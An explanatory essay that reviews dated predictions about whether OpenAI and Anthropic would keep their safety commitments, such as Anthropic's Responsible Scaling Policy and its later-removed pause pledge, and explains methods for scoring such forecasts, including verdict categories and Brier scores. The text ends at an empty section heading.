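# Predictions about safety-motivated AI labs and how they have turned out

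## What critics and supporters of the labs disagree about

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models, and each began with the claim that people worried about dangerous AI should help to build it. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research group, and several of its employees left to set up Anthropic as a rival in 2021. Both are "safety-motivated labs", meaning companies that build advanced AI and give reducing its dangers as a main reason for doing so. Supporters and critics of such labs have predicted how they would behave under financial and competitive pressure, and enough time has passed to check many of those predictions.

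### What the two labs said they were for

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI for the good of all humanity, free of any "need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever directed research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors including Altman and Musk committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The founders also said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

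OpenAI's launch announcement says more about money than about danger. It says that how much human-level AI could help society is hard to fathom, and that the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly" is equally hard to imagine. The founders' remedy was a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. One mention of safety is now missing from the text. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, titled *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the phrase now ends at "as possible".

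Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei as chief executive and president. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. When Anthropic (2021) announced an early $124 million funding round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, it called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it expected to concentrate on research for the time being. Even then, the plan included advancing capabilities, and Dario Amodei said the goal was to make the advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them.

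Two years later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a fuller explanation. It said that a major reason Anthropic exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Kaplan, in *Jared Kaplan statement*, gave the US Senate the same reason in nearly the same words. The 2023 essay also said that Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation evaluate both the models and their safety.

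That plan led to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The policy groups models by how dangerous they are into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and higher tiers require stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic has changed the policy several times, and in February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

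### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Supporters assume that powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular group builds it. If so, a cautious developer who stays out doesn't prevent the technology and only changes who is in the lead when dangerous models arrive. Anthropic has used this reasoning to describe its position as "a calculated bet", in a passage that Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted mockingly in December 2025. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015, when they wrote that it would be important to have a public-spirited institution in the lead once human-level AI came within reach.

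The premise alone would justify very little, since a worried researcher could work on small models at a university. Anthropic's essay therefore also argues that safety research needs large models. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods do not work at all on small models. The essay's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with less human feedback, and debate, in which models argue against each other so that a person can judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

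Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said it had to make every effort to avoid this. It also said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act but gave no rule for balancing the two risks.

Anthropic's strategy is meant to be worthwhile whether AI safety proves easy, hard or essentially impossible. If safety is easy, Anthropic reasoned, its own choices matter less, because catastrophic failures were unlikely anyway. If safety is hard but achievable, the lab's methods could make the difference. If it is essentially impossible, the lab's job is to gather the evidence and warn governments and other institutions so that they can stop the development of dangerous systems. This last role would be the most demanding,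 because the company would have to publish the case against its own product.

Two further arguments are about a lab's influence on competitors and legislators. Dario Amodei predicts a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a successful lab's safety practices. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he defended Anthropic in October 2026 by saying that showing how to build the technology responsibly can "raise the bar for the entire industry", and that only a lab at the frontier can do this. The second argument is that legislators listen to a company with leading models and large revenues more than they listen to a think tank. Most of this case comes from Anthropic, which is an interested party, but one of its critics accepts part of it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that commercial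 success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

### The case against

Critics first dispute the premise that advanced AI is coming anyway. They argue that every serious entrant speeds up the race by raising money, training staff, showing investors what is possible and giving competitors a reason to hurry, so the founders of safety-motivated labs helped create the conditions they cite as their excuse. Some critics also hold that no safety result from either lab could make up for the time lost.

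The two sides hardly disagree here about how dangerous the technology is. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this response more shocking than the resignation.

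Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that a lab might be unable to stop its development and might be safer than its rivals. He says he has no confident answer on whether that makes building it moral, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. His complaint is therefore partly about Anthropic's conduct, because he thinks a lab that believed its own account of the danger would behave differently.

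CA23 doubts, on more practical grounds, that a careful lab's lead over its competitors will be long enough to help. With a lead, the lab could pause to do safety research without falling behind. CA23 takes this to be Anthropic's actual plan, but expects the lead to be less than a month when the time comes to pause.

Critics and supporters also disagree about whether a mission, a charter and a staff who care about safety can withstand commercial pressure, which both sides acknowledge. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives, and that the industry should not police itself. He grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine. His argument does not depend on bad faith, since a company must pay for computing power and satisfy its investors whatever its founders believe. OpenAI's founders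 seem to have agreed in 2015, which is why they put so much emphasis on being a non-profit, and Amodei himself has warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

The last charge is that talk of safety shields the labs from scrutiny. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calls Anthropic the "most insidious" AI company. Elmore says it does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be safe in the right hands, which nobody yet knows. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a different complaint. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she uses "veneer of safety" to describe a company that has attended to possible catastrophes but neglected the errors and misuse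 of the chatbots it already sells. A prediction that satisfied Elmore might not satisfy Khlaaf, so the critics cannot be treated as a single forecaster.

### The quarrel in late 2026

For most of its history, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers among its closest allies, and most of its early employees came from that community. The alliance broke publicly on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* was published. In three sentences, its signers say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems) "yet races to build it first", and that it uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

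The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the Statement. The signers rarely agree on anything about AI, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). They include Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of the open-source company Hugging Face also signed, as did the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists and a former prime minister of Nepal. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) counted about 430 names by the evening of 19 November, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 five days later.

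The breadth of the coalition shows that many kinds of people distrust the company. It is weaker evidence for any particular charge, because an accelerationist can hardly object to speed itself, and some signers may care about only one clause. In the Statement, the signers also judge past actions, which is different from having predicted them.

Responding to critics in general and not to the Statement by name, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Dario Amodei had given a more detailed reply the month before, to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine objections to the company, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, the loosened RSP and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made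 AI safer at a commercial cost, including supporting a California safety law and delaying the general release of the company's Mythos-class models by about four months.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei treated four of Calvin's charges as ordinary business, defended two as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the remaining three better. Both lists cover roughly the same year and are largely accurate. But each man chose his items after the events, and nobody set a rule in advance for how many compute deals outweigh one delayed model.

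### What each side should expect to see

Part of the dispute can't be settled by looking at how the labs have behaved. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so nobody can directly measure how much it sped up the race. Mowshowitz adds that opinions of the company depend on how hard people think the safety problem is. Someone who thinks care and operational excellence will suffice can admire Anthropic, while someone who thinks the problem requires much more can agree on every fact and still find the outlook grim.

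However, both cases imply conduct predictions, which are dated statements about what a lab will do rather than what AI will be able to do. These predictions fall into five groups.

| Family | If the supporters are right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | The lab stays close enough to the front for its research and avoids setting the pace | The lab trains or releases models ahead of every rival |
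| Commercial pressure | It gives up revenue when safety requires it | Revenue wins, and structures meant to protect the mission give way |
| Pausing | It stops when its safeguards are not ready, as promised | It rewrites the promise before the promise costs much |
| Lobbying | It backs rules that would bind itself | It praises regulation in general and weakens actual bills |
| Safety investment | It spends heavily on safety, and rivals follow | Safety's share shrinks as the company grows, and rivals copy only the products |

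The frontier row separates the two sides less clearly than it appears to, because the supporters' position has changed. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating dangerous technology while keeping its researchers from falling far behind. By October 2026 Amodei was arguing that the whole strategy depends on being at the frontier. A supporter who accepts the later argument expects Anthropic to build leading models, as critics do, so a leading model is little evidence for either side. The two sides disagree more sharply about pausing. A careful lab's promise to stop is worth something only if the lab will keep it when stopping would hurt the lab, which is when critics expect the lab to break it.

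## How to find dated predictions and make them scorable

Scoring predictions starts from what people said before the events, whereas Amodei and Calvin picked their evidence afterward. The scorer finds the original words and their date, then works out whether they forecast anything. If they do, the scorer writes down what would make the forecast true or false and which source to check, and only then looks up the outcome and gives a verdict.

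### Finding and dating the original words

Predictions about AI labs mostly circulate as paraphrases, which are often bolder than the originals. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. The "may" makes this a much weaker claim than a flat expectation, but people often misremember it as one, according to *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

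Collections of quotations can help locate the original statements. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies. It includes only failures, so it can't show how often the companies keep their promises.

Official documents need care too, since companies revise them. In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter Obsolete that Anthropic had released a model without meeting a requirement it had promised to meet. Anthropic's web page listing the versions of its policy did not explicitly highlight the change to that promise, though Lovely later added that a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. A scorer who relied on the current policy and the first version of Lovely's article would have missed both the original promise and the PDF.

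A statement can only predict events that happen after it was written. On 23 May 2025, Greenblatt (2025) complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements for ASL-3 models shortly before announcing its ASL-3 protections. In what appears to be the LessWrong discussion of that complaint, a commenter wrote that they had long assumed a lab would swiftly revise its policy, or adjust its tests, if the policy got in the way of a release, and took the news as confirmation. The comment can't be scored as a prediction of the May 2025 change, which had already happened, but it does count as a written forecast of later changes, including the removal of the pause commitment in February 2026.

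Another commenter in the same discussion expected more specifically that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, its leaders would do what they thought best anyway. They might work within the wording, edit it in defensible ways, or loosen it openly and point to competitors with worse precautions. In February 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which comes close to the open loosening that the commenter described. But the commenter had listed almost every way of continuing, so the testable part of the forecast is that Anthropic would not stop.

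### Separating forecasts from promises, hopes and complaints

Few people who write about the labs set out to make forecasts, and a single paragraph may mix several kinds of statement. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A promise is a commitment to act, and it gives us a prediction to score when someone says how likely the speaker is to keep it.

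Supporters of responsible scaling policies often expressed hopes. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea, wrote in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's raised the probability of a pause if protective measures weren't ready in time. He gave no number or deadline. Even if nobody pauses, the probability may have risen, for instance from 2 to 5 percent, so no single outcome can show that he was wrong.

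Critics' statements had the same problem. In *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos said he expected the framework to be "negative by default". To make this a scorable forecast, he would need to say what quantity would fall and compared with what. Four days later Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt published a dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), which includes the remark that Anthropic's document was basically an IOU on the most important questions. That is a complaint about what the document left out, and someone could make it while still expecting Anthropic to fill the gaps later.

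Some complaints do contain a forecast. Replying to an essay on Anthropic's strategy, the LessWrong user aysja objected that the policy had no clear red lines and left Anthropic to judge its own test results. A reader can check those objections against the policy's text immediately. But aysja also doubted that Anthropic would treat "anything but unequivocal evidence as suggesting enough danger to stop", and worried that it would "keep deciding to scale". A scorer can test that forecast against what Anthropic later does.

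The result depends on which version of the forecast the scorer tests. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it described the ambiguity that aysja had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies had also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic said it had put the stricter safeguards in place as a precaution in such cases. Events up to February 2026 support the forecast if it meant that ambiguous evidence would not stop Anthropic from building more capable models, but not if it meant that Anthropic would ignore such evidence altogether. The first, narrower reading is fairer, because aysja wrote about stopping.

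### Writing the rule and giving a verdict

A scorer needs resolution criteria, meaning a written rule for what observation, by what date and from what source, would make the prediction true or false. Reactions to Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 show why. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) linked to the essay on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But Amodei wrote "delayed", and in the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

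Someone who predicted that Anthropic would never pause could therefore claim to be right by using Amodei's vocabulary, and an opponent could claim to be right by using StanislavKrym's. Observers also disagree about whether six weeks is long. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland judged that the essay as a whole was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough.

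In April 2026, months before the delay, Zvi Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Committing himself in advance was good practice, but he didn't say how long "extended" was or how to measure the cost. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with the question of what concrete steps pacing the frontier would require. To make his pledge scorable, he needed to answer that question in April. For example, he could have promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic, before the end of 2027, held back training or release of its most capable model for at least 60 days and gave safety as the main reason. A threshold of 30 or 180 days would also work if chosen before the event.

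The rule should also name the source that will settle whether the prediction came true. For changes to a policy, the dated versions of the policy are enough. Outsiders often have only a company's own statements about what happens inside it, and some of those statements are more reliable than others. Redwood Research puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks but believes specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models), because the company has more checks against false statements there.

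Once the outcome is known, the scorer gives one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened by the deadline, on the plainest reading of the words |
| Partly borne out | One part came true and another did not, or equally fair readings give different answers |
| Not borne out | The deadline passed without the event |
| Too early to say | The deadline is still ahead |
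| Cannot be resolved | The original words are missing or too vague, or outsiders cannot observe the outcome |

Many old predictions have no deadline, so the scorer has to supply one from the context and use the same date for a prediction and its opposite. Without a deadline, a breach on any later day would confirm "Anthropic will break its promise" and refute "Anthropic will keep its promise", but no amount of good conduct would ever settle either prediction.

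### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. After Anthropic removed its pause commitment, he wrote that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in the Responsible Scaling Policy. He asked only that people change their views and not be surprised every time that "Eliezer was right to call it empty".

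A LessWrong commenter was willing to do so, but first wanted to read where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty. The commenter asked other readers for a link and searched, partly with Claude's research tool. The closest match in Yudkowsky's own posts was a remark that failing to keep testing an AI as it grows into a superintelligence would be a relatively undignified way to die, followed by "Any takers besides Anthropic?" His 2025 book with Nate Soares describes the pressures on executives to race. His institute had argued in papers that tests of this kind can't prove a model safe. The commenter pointed out that a policy can be far too weak without being empty, and suspected "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction", meaning an account of a past event presented as foresight.

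Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that during a long conversation with him and Anthropic staff at LessOnline, a 2024 conference, Yudkowsky had "pretty clearly made a bunch of predictions of this kind". He said many of those present could probably confirm this. The commenter objected that this was second-hand evidence from someone with a conflict of interest, about a conversation two years earlier. Nobody had supplied the exact prediction, how confident Yudkowsky was, or what else he had predicted then. Habryka answered that a loud, clear statement to thirty or more people is about as close to a public record as one usually gets. He granted that his own testimony was weak evidence, but thought that the recollections of two or three others would be valuable. The commenter accepted this, but warned that ten witnesses would each tend to remember a slightly different version.

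By the end they nearly agreed, because the commenter had separated two claims. The first is that Yudkowsky never trusted the policy, which is easy to believe on his word alone and more credible with Habryka's testimony. The second is that Yudkowsky is an unusually good forecaster, which needs much stronger evidence because it is meant to justify deferring to him. Witnesses would have to agree on the words he used, how confident he was, and which of his predictions failed as well as which came true. The Anthropic staff in the room would be especially useful witnesses, since they have no obvious reason to flatter him. The same standard applies to the private assurances about not pushing the frontier that some critics say Anthropic's employees gave them.

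Even an agreed wording would leave "empty" open to interpretation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new policy turns some of the old unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will only "strive to advance". It also keeps some commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as maintaining at least ASL-3 protections once its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky was right if "empty" meant that the promise to pause would not hold, but wrong if it meant that the policy would produce no safeguards. Without the original words, nobody can say which he meant, so his claim cannot be resolved, though this does not imply that he made it up.

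Other critics left a better record, including Mikhail Samin, whom the commenter mentioned. In November 2025, Samin posted an argument that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. That was about three months before the policy changed, so anyone can check what he said and decide how much came true.

### What counts as a track record

People disputed Yudkowsky's forecasting record before Anthropic changed its policy. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says nobody can predict when, and claims credit whenever the market falls. To earn credit, Jotto999 argued, forecasters must publish their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck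 or cherry-picking.

Yudkowsky had mocked the users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, for being slow to see that AI was advancing quickly, but he hadn't entered his own forecasts for comparison. He said that naming particular years was harmful, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and credited Yudkowsky for his bets with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Christiano.

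Readers of the post found that its author, Jotto999, had also overstated Yudkowsky's claims in paraphrasing him. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Others tried to score a well-known debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon AI would make progress, but thought his picture of a tiny team taking over the world looked worse as AI projects grew to cost billions of dollars. Zack Davis found that language models had plainly falsified one of Hanson's predictions, but warned that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record.

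The four conditions in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* would exclude nearly everything either side has said about how AI labs behave. A scorer can relax the requirement for probabilities and still check whether the predicted events happened. Publication in advance matters more, because without it a supposed forecast may be only an opinion about the past.

### Whether to "tally only how things end up"

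Yudkowsky also asked people who want to see how often his cynicism proves right to "tally only how things *end up*", and not to declare him wrong whenever a company makes a promise it hasn't yet had to keep or shows an arguable sign of hope. This rule is partly sound. Counting a promise to pause as a pause would be a mistake, because a company can make the promise without changing anything it does that day.

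But the rule doesn't set a date for judging how things have ended up. Because a broken promise looks final straight away and a kept one could still be broken next year, a critic can count each breach immediately and ask for more time over each success. Over the years, this would skew the tally against the labs even if they behaved well most of the time. Supporters could abuse the rule too, by arguing that a weakened policy will prove wise in the long run and that nobody should judge it yet. Anthropic's training delay is a fair test of the rule. It was due to last until January, so in early December 2026 nobody can yet say that Anthropic completed it. A critic who wants to wait until January before counting the delay as a success should agree now to count it then if Anthropic completes it.

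Yudkowsky also said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies renege on every promise to do something safe and expensive later "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. The claim about the past depends on Yudkowsky's memory. It can also be treated as a forecast from early 2026 about every such promise that falls due afterwards, and scored if somebody lists those promises before the companies keep or break them.

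His complaint about people who are "always surprised in the same direction" also needs some qualification. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a misconception that people should never be able to predict which way their beliefs will move. Someone who is 80 percent sure that a lab will keep a promise should expect, most of the time, to become surer. Only the average of their possible future beliefs has to match their current one, and here it does, because an 80 percent chance of rising to certainty and a 20 percent chance of falling to zero average out at 80 percent. So a single broken promise isn't a sign of bad reasoning in someone who gave it a 20 percent chance. Three in a row would be, if they were independent, because the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. But three broken promises by one company under the same pressures are not independent, so they are weaker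 evidence that a supporter reasoned badly than three by unrelated companies would be.

### Putting numbers on vague words

Redwood Research has shown well how to score a loosely worded forecast. In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. About seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly.

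The post charitably treated the forecast as a claim about Anthropic, since it would look considerably worse as a claim about all professional programming. Even then, whether it came true depended on what counts as code. AI was writing perhaps 50 percent of the lines that engineers merged into shared code across the company, though a minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. Counting all useful code, including scripts that people run once and throw away, would bring the company's overall share closer to 90 percent than to 50. The post argued that most people have merged code in mind, and concluded that the forecast had probably failed.

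The author then turned the wording into a probability. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, which implies about a 65 percent chance of success within six months. The forecast concerns capability, so it does not belong in a tally of predictions about conduct, but the same method can be applied to words such as "pause", "frontier" and "commitment".

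With a probability in hand, a scorer can use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. If Amodei's forecast is read as 65 percent, it scores 0.65², or about 0.42.

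Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so reporting a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

A prediction can't be scored if its wording is too vague. If a supporter wrote in 2023 that there was "a reasonable chance" that Anthropic's policy would force it to pause, and the policy never did, we couldn't tell whether the forecast was wrong. Evan Hubinger made a forecast of roughly this kind, and Habryka set up a prediction market on it.

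| If "a reasonable chance" meant | Score if the event did not happen | Score if it did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same sentence can get an excellent score or one no better than a coin toss, depending on what probability its wording is taken to mean. A forecaster who explains the wording afterwards will be tempted to say it meant 10 percent if the event didn't happen and 50 percent if it did. Unless the forecaster gave a number at the time, the scorer should therefore report the whole range of possible scores.

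A Brier score also differs from a verdict because it takes the forecaster's probability into account. If somebody gave a pause a 30 percent chance and no pause came, the verdict is "not borne out", even though the forecaster gave that outcome a 70 percent chance. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether 30 percent was the right figure.

### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were. After Anthropic changed its policy, one critic wrote that it had been "completely obvious from day one" that incentives would force the company to abandon such things. But prediction market traders had at one point given Anthropic roughly a one-in-three chance of pausing for at least a month. Some people did foresee the outcome, and a dated forecast is the simplest way to tell them from those who only feel they did.

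A scorer can also go wrong by counting only the hits. If a critic made twenty predictions and five came true, quoting only those five makes the critic look infallible. A scorer can avoid this by collecting every conduct prediction from a person or document before checking any, then publishing them all, including those that nobody can resolve. Leaving out the unresolvable ones gives vague forecasters an unfair advantage, because they never appear in the list of people who were wrong. Redwood Research worried about this when criticising Amodei, and promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions.

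Definitions shift, often without any intent to deceive. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said in 2026 that no version of the policy had been particularly clear about what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. He also admitted that he and many colleagues had made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. A scorer should use the meaning a reasonable reader would have taken from the words at the time, and note when another reading would change the verdict.

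Finally, almost everyone who knows enough to judge these predictions has a stake in the answer. Anthropic wants to be seen as keeping its promises, which campaign groups have reason to dispute. Even the Redwood post was written by someone who had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, and who claimed to have won "a little over 1 bit" of credit from him. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other person gave it, so the writer was claiming to have put the chance that Amodei would be wrong at more than 70 percent, against Amodei's implied 35 percent. But the post also quotes Amodei's exact words, defines what it counted as code and lists its sources, some of them private conversations with Anthropic employees. A reader who suspects bias can therefore redo most of the scoring under a different definition.

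## Predictions about pushing the frontier and speeding up the race

The oldest predictions about OpenAI and Anthropic concern whether they would speed up the AI race. Critics began writing about OpenAI within days of its launch, so their predictions can now be checked against almost eleven years of events. Predictions about Anthropic are harder to score because many rest on people's memories of what its leaders said in private.

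### OpenAI's promise of openness

In December 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source rather than usable only by a company such as Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said. Levy then asked whether sharing the technology would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs, held by many people, would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people does now.

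In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that worrying about who will use a superhuman AI is misplaced, because it assumes that somebody can control the AI. He described a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will keep testing until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good an advantage. Open publication removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

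Alexander said explicitly that the argument assumed AI would be hard to control and that there would be a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to respond to. He granted that if progress was slow and control easy, OpenAI's plan made sense, since the main danger would then be one owner with too much power.

OpenAI later became less open. It delayed releasing the code of its language model GPT-2 by about nine months, and in June 2020 it offered the much larger GPT-3 through an online interface without publishing the model itself. Altman's forecast that everyone would get everything was wrong. Alexander's warning was conditional on OpenAI's openness, so it can't be judged right or wrong. He had also hoped that the founders would correct a mistake if they had made one, and that they had some process for deciding which results to hold back. That hope was borne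 out, at least for the leading models.

However, OpenAI kept describing its methods in papers, in enough detail for outsiders such as the programmer Connor Leahy to train their own versions of its models. Some of the information Dr. Amoral needed was therefore still public.

Eleven years later, a developer who relies on published models is some way behind the leaders. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the best "open weights" model (one that anybody may download and run) 12 points below the top model on its index. The gap was 3 points before the company revised the index. That model's weights had not yet been released, so developers using what they could already download were at least as far behind. Progress has also taken years and left several companies close together, which is nearer to the gradual case in which Alexander thought openness was reasonable,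 though a hard takeoff could still happen later.

### The race with DeepMind

In 2017 a LessWrong post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, made a more specific forecast. It argued that DeepMind, Google's London lab, had been far enough ahead in advanced AI to stop and check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. Now that OpenAI was a credible competitor, DeepMind had less time to be careful, even if it was inclined to be. Each team might also cut corners because it trusted itself more than the other. By publishing its results, OpenAI would help more competitors to appear, and some of those might care less about safety.

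The prediction of a rivalry came true. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of the launch of GPT-3. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged DeepMind with their other main AI group to build a competing product, Gemini.

The forecast about new competitors did less well, though it can fairly be called partly borne out. GPT-3 interested researchers at Meta and at Chinese companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu. But OpenAI's closest new competitor, Anthropic, was founded by former OpenAI staff, not by outsiders who had read its papers. The post also gave no way to tell whether a competitor was less committed to safety.

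The author also predicted that if neither lab was doing work that mattered for superintelligence, OpenAI would harm safety by drawing off money, talent and attention. The funder Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in exchange for a board seat. The grant was bigger than the funder's recent grants to four AI safety groups combined. The author expected long-run safety organisations to find it harder to raise money and recruit.

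Nobody knows how much those organisations would have raised without OpenAI. Some safety funding has grown since then. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn says his giving rises and falls with his wealth, some of which comes from AI companies, so the race may have contributed to the increase.

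The author thought this second case was more likely. But today's strongest models come from the kind of research that OpenAI and DeepMind were doing, so the forecasts that came true were for the case the author thought less likely. The author should therefore get a little less credit for them.

One of the post's readers, who had worked on machine learning at a start-up, predicted that developers would become much more careful as superintelligence came closer. The start-up's staff had discussed superintelligence over lunch and thought it a real but distant problem. This prediction can't be resolved either without a way to measure how careful developers are.

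The 2017 post's author couldn't understand how sincere safety researchers, such as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, fitted into an organisation that was speeding up AI. Three years later, Amodei was leading the work on GPT-3.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

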